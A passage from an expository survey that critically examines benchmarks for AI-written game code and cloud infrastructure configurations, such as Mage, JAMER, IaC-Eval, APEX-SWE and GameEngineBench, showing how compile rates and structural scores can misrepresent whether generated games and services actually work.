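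Liu and Tatar conclude that in this setting compiling is "anti-correlated" with functional correctness. They attribute this to the tendency of models given only a plain description to write tiny programs, such as a scene with a single object, which offer few opportunities for errors. Structured inputs made models write far more code, with more opportunities for errors. The compiler reported missing types 469 times in programs based on structured inputs, and never in those based on plain descriptions.

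### Is compiling really anti-correlated with correctness?

The score of 0.12 contains almost no information about the games. In three of the 26 originals (Evade, Guard and Survive), the extraction program found no path to winning. Liu and Tatar set F1 to 1 when the program finds no path in either the original or the model's code. Every model given a plain description scored zero on the other 23 games, as an empty file would, so its average was 3/26, or about 0.12. Liu and Tatar attribute the low score to a failure to trace the paths. The same three games also raise the scores for structured inputs. Without them, the lowest score in the table would fall from 0.61 to about 0.56.

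A game can score zero without being bad, because the plain descriptions cover a type of goal and the grader compares the result with one particular game of that type. The description of Stealth, which Liu and Tatar print in a later paper, discusses the game *Thief: The Dark Project* and children's hiding games but doesn't mention the reference game's blue square, red guards or orange cones of vision. A model could make an excellent stealth game from this description and match none of the reference game's script names, which would be a false rejection.

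The gap in scores between plain descriptions and structured inputs is much smaller for component types, whose names mostly come from Unity, than for script names, which the original game's designer chose. Among the games that ran, those by Qwen3-Coder, the 30-billion-parameter model, scored 0.32 for component types with plain descriptions, and 0.48 and 0.56 with the structured inputs. The corresponding scores for script names were 0.15, 0.83 and 0.84.

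The structured inputs also contained many of the answers. They include the full code of the original functions and list the same winning steps that the grader looks for. A high F1 score therefore partly measures how faithfully a model copied its input. Google's Gemma 4 averaged 0.92 for winning steps across its 78 programs based on whole-scene inputs, but none of them compiled.

Another problem is that the claimed correlation is between averages for three kinds of input, not between results for individual programs. Even if the programs that compile were always closer to the original than those that don't, for each kind of input, the compile rate and the average similarity could still move in opposite directions, because structured inputs make every program both longer and more like the original. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-Coder's compile rate was 23% with plain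 descriptions, 29% with the smaller structured input and 42% with the larger one, and both structured inputs also raised its F1 score. Liu and Tatar published the results of every attempt, so other researchers could look for a correlation within each kind of input.

Finally, nobody played the generated games. Liu and Tatar list this as a limitation, since runtime success shows only that the scene-building code finished.

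Two of the study's lessons hold despite these objections. A program can pass both build checks even if it contains very little of a game. A compile rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the model tried to write, because a more ambitious program can fail in more places. Neither lesson implies that working code is less likely to be correct than broken code.

### JAMER's Godot projects

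Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JAMER*, ran much larger games with simulated input. They drew on public Godot projects, many of them made for game jams, which are contests to build a game in two or three days. They began with about 240,000 repositories and kept 37,638 that met basic criteria, such as using Godot 4 and having at least 1,200 lines of code. Even among these projects, which people had made and published, more than three quarters failed the build checks, often because of missing files or incompatible versions.

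The benchmark contains 300 of the projects that passed, and a person played each one for three to five minutes to confirm that it worked. A third are small (under 4,000 lines of code), a third are medium-sized and a third are large (over 15,000 lines). In one set of tasks, Sun and colleagues remove some or all of a project's code and ask a model to restore it. In another, the model makes a new game from a theme such as "Stuck in a loop", with or without a description of the gameplay.

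The grader works in four stages:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L1 | The grader checks that the project file, the main scene and all the scripts and scenes they refer to exist |
| L2 | Godot compiles the code, and the grader looks for input handling and a game loop |
| L3a | The game runs for 30 seconds without input and must not crash |
| L3b | The game runs for 60 seconds with simulated input while a program records what happens |

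The first three levels are pass-or-fail and amount to a thorough build check. L3b checks how the running game behaves in response to input, but it has no pass mark. The simulated player tries to get past the menu in the first ten seconds, then repeats actions suited to the type of game, such as running and jumping, without trying to win.

Two scores from 0 to 1 supplement the levels. The structure score uses seven quantities: the numbers of scripts, scenes, input actions, functions, nodes and signals, and the share of functions that aren't empty. (Signals are messages that Godot's nodes send one another, for example when the player presses a button.)

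```
structure score = average of min(value / reference value, 1)
```

The behaviour score uses six counts from the 60-second run, including how many nodes the game adds and removes and how often objects change position. It also compares the kinds of signal the game sends. When a model restores an existing project, the original supplies the reference values:

```
similarity of a count = 1 − |value − reference| / max(value, reference)
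similarity of signals = kinds sent by both games / kinds sent by either game
behaviour score       = average of all the similarities
```

If objects change position 100 times in the original and 60 times in the restored version, the similarity for that count is 0.6.

This works as a rough comparison with a known game, but it can miss a fault that ruins the game. Suppose the eight-box game were a Godot project and the restored version left one box without its script. The player would move as before and nearly all the counts would match, so a game that nobody could win would score highly. The recording program also misses purely visual changes. It detected no meaningful behaviour in 416 projects that had passed the build checks. Sun and colleagues inspected 50 of these and found that 44% were games that responded only visually, such as with animations.

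### From 80.4% to 5.7%

Sun and colleagues removed the code from 30% to 50% of the functions in each project. On average, the nine models they tested produced a version that passed L3a for 80.4% of small projects, 34.7% of medium-sized ones and 5.7% of large ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the large projects, with 12%. Each model answered without running the project.

Larger projects also had more code to restore. The median large project has 9.4 times as many lines as the median small one. If every stretch of code carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, a success rate of 80.4% on small projects would imply 0.804^9.4, or about 13%, on large ones. The same calculation gives 60% for medium-sized projects. The measured rates are lower, so something else, such as more connections between files, probably also made larger projects harder. Size alone could still account for much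 of the drop in success rate.

More projects ran when entire scripts were missing than when only functions were, even though the models had more code to write. On medium-sized projects, the average pass rate at L3a was 49% with whole scripts missing and 35% with only functions missing. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model writing a whole script can make it consistent with itself, whereas a single function has to fit the code around it. However, the projects that ran were less like the original when scripts were missing, with a behaviour score of 0.30 compared with 0.48 when functions were missing.

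For example, Kimi K2.5 rewrote a script that makes the camera shake, and its version compiled and shook the camera correctly. But the new script left out variables that other scripts used for zooming and aiming, so those features got worse without any error message.

Compile rate and behaviour score also diverged for new games. When the prompt added a gameplay description to the theme, the compile rate fell for all nine models, from an average of 77% to 60%, while the behaviour score rose for all nine, from 0.15 to 0.23. This supports the second lesson from *Mage*, using stronger models and scores that don't depend on matching names. A model that has to include particular features writes a more complex game and is more likely to break it.

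The theme alone left models free to make very little. Qwen3.5-397B passed all three build checks with a project that had 129 lines for managing terrain and 119 for menus and other displays. The script that should have controlled the player was two lines long.

### Do coding agents improve behaviour?

Sun and colleagues also ran five models inside Claude Code, so that they could debug their projects. Here are the results for games based on a theme and a description:

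| Model | Compiled, alone | Compiled, as agent | Behaviour score, alone | Behaviour score, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3% | 82.7% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.3% | 80.0% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.7% | 78.0% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GLM-5 | 61.3% | 77.3% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.3% | 70.7% | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents get projects to compile without improving their behaviour. But the behaviour score seems to cover only the projects that ran. On the restoration tasks, GPT-5.4 had an average behaviour score of 0.56 on large projects, although only 7% of them ran. If the other 93% had counted as zero, the average couldn't have exceeded 0.07.

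If the table's averages also leave out games that failed to run, they understate what the agents achieved. Claude's games ran 50% of the time without the agent and 80% with it. If failures counted as zero, the agent would raise Claude's average behaviour score from 0.13 to 0.22. DeepSeek and Kimi would gain slightly, while GLM and Qwen would still score lower with the agent. An agent may also get weak projects to run that would otherwise have crashed, which lowers the average among those that run. The evidence therefore shows no consistent gain in the quality of running games, but somebody using Claude would still have been more likely to get a game that ran with the agent than without it.

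The behaviour score has a more serious problem when the model makes a new game, because there is no original to compare it with. Sun and colleagues instead use averages from their dataset as reference values. In projects with rich behaviour, the average game added 4,720 nodes and removed 4,412 in the 60-second run. A shooting game that creates a node for every bullet could reach such numbers, but a good puzzle game might add none.

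For new games, the grader also averages only the nonzero counts, provided there are at least two, so adding a feature can lower a game's score. For example, a game might match the average for movement, add ten coins, and do nothing else that the grader records. It would score 1 for movement and 10/4,720 for added nodes, an average of 0.50. If the coins also disappeared when the player collected them, the game would score 10/4,412 for removed nodes, and its average would drop to 0.33.

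The structure score has the same bias towards size. A complete Godot version of the eight-box game might have three scripts, one scene, four input actions, six functions, 15 nodes and no signals. It would score about 0.27 against the dataset averages, which include 26 scripts, 22 scenes and 129 functions. The lowest structure score of any model that made games from a theme alone was also about 0.27.

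Fine-tuning results suggest that projects score higher partly because they resemble a typical game-jam project. Sun and colleagues trained the smallest model, Qwen3.5-27B, on thousands of other projects from their dataset. Its behaviour score for games made from a theme alone rose from 0.09 to 0.21, above the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and every agent, although only 62% of its games ran. It also began defining keys in Godot's input settings, as the human developers usually did, instead of writing them directly into scripts. This makes controls easier to change later, but a player wouldn't notice the difference.

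### Why 10,400 Unity scripts failed

Liu and Tatar's *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes* (July 2026) counts the compiler errors in 10,400 scripts. Four models, again with 7 to 30 billion parameters, wrote the scripts for the same 26 types of goal. The models were never given the compiler's messages, so every script was a first draft. For three quarters of the scripts, the model first wrote its own intermediate representation and then turned it into code. None of the scripts produced a runnable scene.

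Some of them may still have compiled, because a successful script also needed an entry point, a function that the grader recognises as the place to start. Going by the outcomes that Liu and Tatar list, about 2,070 scripts, a fifth of the total, compiled but had no entry point. Among scripts written from plain descriptions to build a scene in Unity's editor, the share was between 48.5% and 76.5%, depending on the model.

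The prompt for those scripts is two sentences long and doesn't specify an entry point, so a model could fail because the prompt left out something the grader required, as with the function name in SWE-bench's pylint test. Many of these scripts might have failed even with clearer instructions, though. Liu and Tatar found that they typically contained one plausible part of a game, such as a script for detecting contact, and never built a scene.

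The scripts that did not compile produced 90,673 error messages of 99 kinds, which Liu and Tatar sorted into two groups. "Grounding" errors, such as using a Unity function that doesn't exist, supposedly require knowledge of the engine to fix. "Hygiene" errors are plain coding faults such as missing semicolons and brackets. Grounding errors make up 18 of the 99 kinds and 16% of the messages.

However, the totals are misleading because 76% of the messages came from one model, Codestral. In its longer outputs, Codestral stopped writing C# partway through and continued with formatted documentation, which the compiler rejected line by line. One script produced 2,066 messages. Without Codestral, the two most common kinds of grounding error make up about 48% of the messages.

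Liu and Tatar conclude that missing engine knowledge is the main obstacle, but their categories don't establish this. In one attempt at a stealth game, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder attached a script called `GuardAI` to a guard without writing that script. It did the same with five other scripts, and the compiler produced 31 error messages about the six missing types. Liu and Tatar count these as grounding errors, but Unity doesn't supply a `GuardAI`, and a programmer making this game would expect to write one. These errors may therefore come from an unfinished program rather than missing knowledge of Unity. Missing types make up 85% of the grounding errors, and the census gives no way to separate invented Unity features from scripts the model failed to write.

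A second version of the task, in which Qwen3-Coder was told to define all the gameplay scripts in the same file, supports the same conclusion. Missing-type errors fell from 6.1 to 1.4 per script that produced compiler messages. The comparison is imperfect because a format check rejected many more scripts in this version before they reached the compiler. Some errors do reflect ignorance of the engine. The prompts in *Mage*, for instance, include a warning to use Unity's `drag` setting because `linearDamping` doesn't exist in that version.

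The mix of errors also changes with the amount of code. When Qwen3-Coder worked from a plain description of Capture, in which the player takes something that resists, its scripts produced only seven errors, all grounding errors. With the strictest intermediate representation, it wrote much longer scripts and made 652 errors, of which 559 were plain coding faults. These longer scripts usually broke before they depended on knowledge of Unity, so the smaller share of grounding errors doesn't mean the model knew Unity better.

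### Why did far more scripts compile in *Mage*?

The census describes *Mage* as also finding "near-zero compilation rates", but the average rate in *Mage* was 54% with plain descriptions. The two studies can be compared directly because both asked Qwen3-Coder to turn a plain description into a single file that builds a scene when the game starts. 83% of its programs compiled in *Mage*, compared with 19% in the census.

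Several set-up differences could explain this. The prompt in *Mage* has a dozen requirements, many of which warn about common Unity mistakes, while the census prompt has only a few. *Mage* also allowed about 32,000 tokens of output. The census allowed 8,192, and 17% of these scripts reached that limit. The census also compiled each script inside a project that already contained all 26 games, so a new script could clash with an existing one of the same name. Nobody tested these differences separately. But the same model went from 19% to 83% on nearly the same request, so a compile rate reflects the prompt and the grader as well as the model.

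The structured inputs differ even more. In *Mage*, a program extracted them from finished games, while in the census the models had to invent their own.

Reported compile rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In an earlier study, *Grounding Machine Creativity in Game Design Knowledge Representations*, Liu and Tatar (2026) reported in March that none of 4,160 scripts by two small models had compiled. The census seems to include the same scripts, since the models, settings and percentages match. In the March paper, 37.5% of DeepSeek-Coder's scripts from plain descriptions timed out while compiling. In the census, 37.5% had compiler errors and the other 62.5% compiled but had no entry point. So most of these scripts had probably compiled in the March study too.

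### What this means for current agents

Experiments with small models that get no feedback are useful for studying first drafts and testing graders. If a grader gives an empty scene the same score as a good game with different script names, the grader is faulty, whichever model made the scene. But these experiments can't show how often a current agent succeeds, because a strong model can read the compiler's message that `GuardAI` is missing, write the script and try again.

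*From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) found that agents' projects nearly always compile and load, but an evaluator playing them reached the ending in only 16% of runs. Build checks have become too easy to distinguish these agents' good work from bad.

Unlike *Mage*, *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026) compares structure and behaviour in the same submissions. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks in Unreal Engine, another widely used game engine. In ten of the tasks, the agent had to add a gameplay feature using Blueprint, Unreal's visual programming system, in which developers connect boxes in a graph. The grader checked the saved files for the required parts, properties and references, then ran the game and tested the feature.

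The agents attempted these tasks with two sets of editing tools. With one set, 45 submissions finished on time and passed the file checks, but 19 of them (42.2%) failed the tests of the running game. With the other set, 20 of 40 failed. In one task, the character had to fall more slowly while gliding and use up a supply of power. Seven submissions passed the file checks and activated the ability when they should have, and six of those used power, but none produced the required glide.

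Every submission that finished on time and passed the gameplay tests also passed the file checks. In these tasks, having the right parts went together with working gameplay but was not enough to make the feature work.

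## What happens when the output is a configuration or a set of services?

A cloud configuration can also pass a build check and still be wrong. Many companies describe their cloud systems in infrastructure code, files that declare which servers, networks and permissions should exist. A tool such as Terraform, which works with most cloud providers, reads the files and creates what they describe. Kubernetes does something similar for containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Its files describe which programs to start and how to connect them. One business application may need dozens of linked Kubernetes objects, and *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) points out that an error in any of them can cause an incident.

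### Five checks on a small website

This simplified Terraform file describes a public website on Amazon's cloud, AWS:

```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "site" {
  ami                    = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type          = "t3.micro"
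  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
}
```

The first block defines a firewall that allows connections from any address (`0.0.0.0/0`) to port 443, the numbered channel that browsers use for encrypted pages. The second block defines a server that starts from a stored disk image, and the block's last line attaches the firewall to it. Before creating anything, Terraform can produce a plan that lists the changes it would make.

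A grader could check that the syntax is valid, that Terraform accepts the plan, that AWS creates everything, that a visitor can open the site, and that nobody has more access than intended. Each of the first four checks misses faults that the next one catches:

| Check passed | Fault it misses | How the next check catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | The last line refers to a firewall called `website`, but its name is `web` | Terraform can't produce a plan |
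| Accepted plan | AWS has withdrawn the disk image | AWS refuses to create the server |
| Successful deployment | Both port numbers are 433 | A browser can't open the site |
| Traffic reaches the service | `from_port` is 0, which opens every port from 0 to 443 | A scan finds port 22, used for remote login, open to everyone |

The last check depends on what the owner wanted. If the site were for staff only, the same file would give too much access.

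### IaC-Eval

*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for this kind of code, contains 458 requests for AWS infrastructure, each with a specification of what the requester wanted. A model writes a Terraform file, Terraform turns it into a plan, and another program compares the plan with the specification. The benchmark does not deploy the infrastructure. One request is for a database proxy with a limit on idle time. The proxy lets many users share a few database connections. The specification accepts any limit from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds, so different correct answers can pass.

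GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 19.4% on the Terraform tasks, compared with 86.6% on the Python problems in EvalPlus. Its high score on short functions didn't carry over to infrastructure code in 2024, but connecting the parts was only one of the difficulties. Terraform's language is also much rarer in public code than Python, and AWS has more than 200 services, each with its own settings. When GPT-4 could consult extracts from the documentation, its score rose to 36.7%.

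IaC-Eval's comparison with the specification can also miss faults. Where a task needs a set of permissions, it checks only that the set exists and isn't empty, so a file that gave a database proxy control of the whole AWS account could pass.

The benchmark also went out of date quickly. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 59% of IaC-Eval's reference solutions passed the planning stage. Kon and colleagues had tested them all, so later changes to Terraform or its AWS plug-in probably broke many of them. Infrastructure code depends on a service that its provider keeps changing, whereas a HumanEval solution from 2021 still gives the same answers today.

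Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of the tasks and corrected some faulty specifications. Some had rejected correct files because they required a value that AWS assigns only after it creates a resource, so the value can't appear in a plan. Jouini also recorded the stage at which each file failed:

| Model | Passed everything | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed the specification |
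|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.0% | 144 tasks | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |

Validation checks the syntax and whether each setting exists. GPT-5.4 made far fewer validation errors than GPT-4o, but more of its files failed the specification. Jouini calls this "failure promotion", because a file that passes the early checks can still fail a later one. Among files that reached the last check, about 19% failed for both models. GPT-5.4's advantage therefore came almost entirely from the earlier checks, though its files for harder tasks probably also reached the last check more often.

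With documentation and up to three retries after error messages, GPT-4o reached 84.4%. Fourteen of its remaining failures were at the last check, and showing the model the text of the specification cut these to three. Jouini concludes that most of the 14 came from missing information rather than lack of ability. That is plausible, since SWE-bench's hidden tests also check for things the model isn't told, but seeing the grader's rules would probably help a model even when the request is perfectly clear.

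### What happens on real AWS?

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether infrastructure files written by models would deploy. They collected 153 tasks involving 58 AWS services and gave six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, an empty AWS account. The models wrote files for CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform. Depending on the model, 21% to 30% of the files deployed on the first attempt. Of the files with valid syntax, 42.7% failed during deployment, and a syntax check alone would not have caught these failures.

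Some of these failures are weak evidence about the models' ability. The most common error was leaving a required value blank, and in some cases the request hadn't supplied that value, such as an email address for alerts. A careful engineer might also leave it blank and ask, but AWS rejects the file whatever the reason for the blank.

Zhang and colleagues then returned the error messages to the models and, if that didn't help, added advice from a cloud engineer. Within 25 attempts every model deployed more than 90% of the tasks, and Claude 3.5 reached 98%. The engineer could see the reference solutions, so the models succeeded partly because they were told the answer.

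Many files that deployed didn't match the request. For 51 randomly chosen tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings that each request called for. On average, 58.8% of the models' final files contained every required resource, and only 25.2% also had every required setting. A file that leaves out the database can deploy more easily than one that includes it.

Zhang and colleagues checked security with Checkov, a program that compares infrastructure code with a list of general rules. The files that deployed satisfied about 75% of the rules on average, but only 8.4% of the deployed files with applicable rules satisfied all of them. That figure is low partly because breaking a single rule counts as failure, and some rules may matter little for a small test system. Still, a broken rule can expose private data without any visible sign.

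Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, on 17 AWS scenarios using Checkov and a second scanner. They describe valid syntax and security as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's success at one does little to predict its success at the other.

General rules can't establish that a program's access is no wider than intended. One way to look for excess permissions is to compare the program's permissions with the actions recorded in its logs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) notes that logs miss code that hasn't run yet. If a program needs the payroll files only for a yearly report, eleven months of logs would make access to them look unnecessary. The paper's tool, PrivLess, works out the necessary permissions from the source code instead.

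A model's score for repairing configurations depends heavily on whether somebody has already diagnosed the fault. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) tested five models on repairing faulty Kubernetes files from a collection of 10,000 files. The best model corrected 38.4% without help, but all five corrected more than 80% when the prompt included the type of fault.

### APEX-SWE

In *APEX-SWE*, a model's script has to work with services that are already running. In one of the 100 integration tasks, the model has to email new contacts and record the time of sending. The tests query the services afterwards, for example to check that an email arrived, and some confirm that a forbidden action did not happen. The tests check behaviour, so a script with the right structure still fails if no email arrives.

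The other 100 tasks test "observability", which here means finding the cause of a failure from a system's records. The model gets a user's complaint, developers' chat messages, and logs in which 10 to 20 lines of symptoms are mixed with 500 to 1,000 ordinary ones. It has no failing test to start from. After it submits a patch, the grader runs fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench.

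Kottamasu and colleagues first reported results for eight models in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a pass@1 of 35% on integration and 15% on observability. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65% of the individual integration tests but completed only 30% of the tasks.

Several failures were mistakes in connecting components. Grok 4 repeatedly tried to reach a simulated version of AWS at `localhost`, an address that refers to the machine or container the program is running in. The simulated AWS was in another container, under the name `localstack`. In another task, Qwen3 Coder renamed a storage bucket from `users-csv-bucket` to `terraform-csv-bucket`. The new name is valid, but any other program that looked for the original name would not find the bucket.

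### Do more services make a task harder?

In a revised version of the paper, Kottamasu and colleagues report a mean pass@1 of 39.5% on tasks with a single service and 18.6% on tasks with two or more. The difficulty of connecting services could explain this gap, but there are other explanations.

Tasks with more services probably also have longer instructions and more tests, and failing any one test can fail the whole task. If a model succeeded with each service 39.5% of the time, independently, it would succeed with two services 15.6% of the time. The measured rate is slightly higher, at 18.6%, so the drop could occur even if joining the services together added no difficulty.

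Some services are also harder to use than others. In the January results, the average score was 28.1% on tasks involving the simulated AWS and 17.4% on those involving the online shop system Medusa. Kottamasu and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with AWS from their training data. If many of the single-service tasks use AWS, this familiarity could account for part of the gap between single-service and integration tasks. DeepSeek V3 scored 24% on integration tasks overall but 6.5% on those with Medusa, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30% overall and 35.5% with Medusa. If extra services caused most of the difficulty, Opus should also have scored poorly on the Medusa tasks, unless those tasks involve few other services.

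The categories are unclear because the paper doesn't define a "service". Every integration task also includes a database and Plane, a project-management application, so a "single-service" task may involve three systems. The two averages are also inconsistent with the rest of the revised results. Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, they combine to 29.7%, but the models' mean score on all integration tasks is 36.8%.

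The number of services may well matter, but these results can't separate its effect from that of general difficulty. A better experiment would compare three versions of one task. In the email example, a model could fetch the contacts in the first, send emails to a supplied list in the second, and do both in the third. If it succeeded less often on the third than its results on the first two would predict, the likely cause would be the difficulty of connecting the two steps.

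Newer models score much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.6% across both kinds of task. Mercor, which built the benchmark, also sells training data. The benchmark's grading may have changed since January, which could explain some of the improvement. In January, the main score depended only on tests, and a judge model's ratings were a separate analysis. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* now lists a judge model together with the tests.

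### A whole service from a README

*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write a service itself, whereas the integration tasks provide working services to connect. The model receives a README, a document that describes a microservice (a small program that other programs call over a network). The README lists the service's endpoints (the addresses at which it accepts requests), what each should return, and details such as how users log in. The model writes all the code and configuration. The benchmark uses 30 services, 22 in Python and eight in Java, including a task manager and a chat room.

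Peng and colleagues report deployment separately from test results. The deployment success rate is the share of services that start, API coverage measures how many of the requested endpoints exist, and pass@1 measures whether the running service gives the right responses. These are the Python results for four systems using Claude:

| System | Deployed | API coverage | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 95.5% | 69.6% | 23.7% |
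| Cursor | 68.2% | 73.9% | 22.2% |
| Google Antigravity | 13.6% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | 13.0% | 73.0% | 2.9% |

Copilot's services nearly always started but often gave wrong responses. MetaGPT wrote slightly more of the requested endpoints than Copilot, but most of its services never started. Reporting only one column would hide one of these problems.

Antigravity's results seem inconsistent, because three of its 22 Python services deployed (about 14%) but its pass@1 is 19%, and a service that hasn't started can't pass its tests. Pass@1 here may be the share of individual tests passed, not the share of services that passed all their tests. Three services with many tests could account for 19% of all the tests. If pass@1 was calculated this way, the table doesn't show how many of Copilot's services worked completely. Alternatively, the deployment check and the tests may have started the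 services in different ways.

Peng and colleagues classified 277 failures. Half came from inconsistencies between files, and another 24% from problems with dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs. Unit tests of single functions would miss many such faults. Some services failed only because their start-up script was missing or badly written, so the rest of their code may have been sound.

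The tests also have limits. Gemini 3 Pro wrote many of them, with other models and a researcher reviewing its work. The number of tests per service varies widely: the user-management service has 69, while Synapse, a real chat server, has five. Each task produces only one service, so RepoGenesis doesn't show whether a model could build several that work together.

### The limits of deployment as a test

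Deploying a model's output takes time and money. Even a simple configuration can take minutes or hours to deploy, according to Kon and colleagues, who avoided deployment for this reason. With 153 tasks and up to 25 attempts at each, testing one model could require thousands of deployments. AWS charges for many resources as long as they exist, so the bill keeps growing if the grader fails to delete them.

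When a deployment fails, Terraform can leave partly built systems behind, so the next attempt starts in a different environment. Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation because it groups everything a file creates, so the grader can delete it all together.

Whether a file deploys also depends on the account. A file that expects an existing network will fail in an empty account, though it might work for the company that requested it. When Zhang and colleagues collected files from Amazon's examples and public repositories, only 200 of the 465 with valid syntax deployed in their account. People had published these files, so a failed deployment doesn't prove that a file never worked.

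The same file also doesn't always give the same result. A region can run out of a type of server, an account can reach its limit, and AWS can withdraw a disk image between two runs. A grader can repeat failed deployments to catch temporary problems, at extra cost, but this doesn't help when AWS has changed permanently, so the reference solutions also need regular testing.

Simulators avoid most of these costs. LocalStack imitates AWS on an ordinary computer, and 56 of the 100 integration tasks in APEX-SWE use it. *IaC Generation with LLMs* also replaced AWS with LocalStack, partly because testing against the real service risked creating resources by accident. However, test results can be wrong where a simulator behaves differently from AWS. If it accepts requests without checking permissions, a script that isn't allowed to read a storage folder will pass in the simulator and fail on AWS.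 If it lacks a feature that AWS has, a correct script that uses the feature will fail in the simulator. Kottamasu and colleagues don't report running the same solutions on real AWS, which would show how often either error occurs.

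## What changes when the grader plays the finished game?

A test of connected services can send a real request and check whether an email arrives. Similarly, a test of a game can press keys while it runs and check what happens. Three benchmarks from 2026 test games inside the engine, and they differ mainly in how much the agent has to deliver. In GameDevBench the agent makes small edits, in GameEngineBench it adds a missing feature, and in CEGame-Bench it builds a complete game.

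### GameDevBench

*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 Godot tasks built from online tutorials. An AI agent drafted the original tasks and their tests, and eight people reviewed every task. The average reference solution changes 114 lines in about five files. About 92 of those lines are in scene files and only 15 are in scripts, so most of the work is placing objects and connecting them.

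In one task, the agent adds a sheet of water, five green spheres and a camera to an empty scene, and the camera has to show all five spheres. The tests run inside Godot, so they can compare the camera's view with the positions of the objects. A unit test couldn't make this comparison for the eight-box game whose last box was off the screen.

Many of the checks concern structure, though. The test-writing guidelines call for confirming that the required nodes are in the right place in the tree and have the right settings, so the instructions have to specify a lot. For a set of menus, they give the exact position of each panel's edges and the name of every button. This makes the grading fair but leaves the agent little to design.

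Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 53.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 52.0%. The eight agents tested in their usual scaffolds averaged 51.4% on gameplay logic and 33.0% on two-dimensional graphics. GPT-5.4 scored about 11 points higher when it could take screenshots of the editor and record video of the game, but Gemini 3 Flash scored about one point lower.

In Chi and colleagues' analysis, a judge model found missing or misplaced nodes in 63.4% of the best systems' failures, while the most common visual faults each appeared in 22.6%. GPT-5.4, for example, had to make falling rain produce splashes. It wrote the right setting with the right value, but put it on the rain's material, which has no such setting, instead of the object that emits the drops. The analysis only partly supports the paper's summary for general readers, which attributes the failures mainly to poor visual understanding. However, the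 tests check for nodes, so they were bound to reveal many node errors.

### GameEngineBench

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) has 110 tasks in which agents rewrite, in C++, working features that were removed from nine Unreal Engine projects. The hidden tests include unit tests, integration tests that create a few objects in an artificial game world, and end-to-end tests that start a full game session.

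In 71 of the tasks, the session is a multiplayer game, where a server holds the official state and each player's computer (a "client") works from a copy. In 53 tasks, some tests inspect a client's copy separately, because a value can be right on the server but never reach the players.

One task is to build a map from pieces at the start of each round, so that two players see the same map. All eleven systems (combinations of a model, a scaffold and sometimes a setting for the length of the model's reasoning) produced code that compiled but failed the test. In ten cases, the server and the client had different layouts, an error that someone who saw only one of them might miss.

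Claude Fable 5 solved the most tasks, 46.4%, but with only 110 tasks, its lead over the next three systems isn't statistically significant. Forty-three tasks were not solved by any system. Only 24 of the 1,210 submissions failed to compile, so most failures had other causes.

Of the 493 submissions that passed every smaller test, 209 (42.4%) failed an end-to-end test. This probably overstates what a normal set of unit and integration tests would miss, because La and colleagues checked each requirement with the simplest kind of test that could detect a violation, and some tasks have no integration tests. On the tasks with integration tests, 69 of 269 submissions (25.7%) passed the smaller tests and then failed in a full session.

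La and colleagues also made 567 mutants of the reference solutions, and the complete test suites caught 97% of them. Of the 67 mutants with a fault in the communication between server and client, unit tests caught none, integration tests 12% and end-to-end tests 85%. But integration tests caught more of the faults inside a single function (51%) than end-to-end tests (42%), so end-to-end tests supplement smaller tests rather than replace them.

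The 97% is optimistic, because La and colleagues had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. In one mutant that still passes, computer-controlled players should arrive in waves, but no more come after the first. The test checks that the timer is running when the match begins but does not wait for a second wave.

The agents could compile their code, but La and colleagues told them not to run the editor or any tests. An agent that could play its own game might well score above 46.4%. In all but six tasks, the tests run with drawing turned off, so they can't show whether a player would see anything on the screen.

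### How can one grader test any game?

CEGame-Bench, the benchmark in *From Code to Playable Systems*, requires an agent to build a whole game in one hour. The agent gets a design document and a starter project. The project opens and runs, and it includes pictures and sounds but none of the game itself. There are 50 games, ten for each of five engines: Godot, Unity, Unreal Engine, Defold (a small engine often used for two-dimensional games) and Roblox Studio, the editor for games on the Roblox platform.

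Two agents may build the same game with entirely different scripts, objects and names, and the grader has to test both. It can do this because the design document serves as a contract. The researchers fixed the document before anyone wrote the grader, and the person who wrote the grader never saw the reference version of the game. Each requirement in the document becomes one or more checks, about 47 per game. These are some of the checks for a game called *Driftfolk Chronicle*:

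| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Pressing Shift makes the player dash | After Shift, the player moves in the direction they are facing |
| A dash uses one charge | The number of charges falls by exactly one |
| The player can't dash again for 0.4 seconds | A second dash fails after 0.2 seconds and works after 0.5 |
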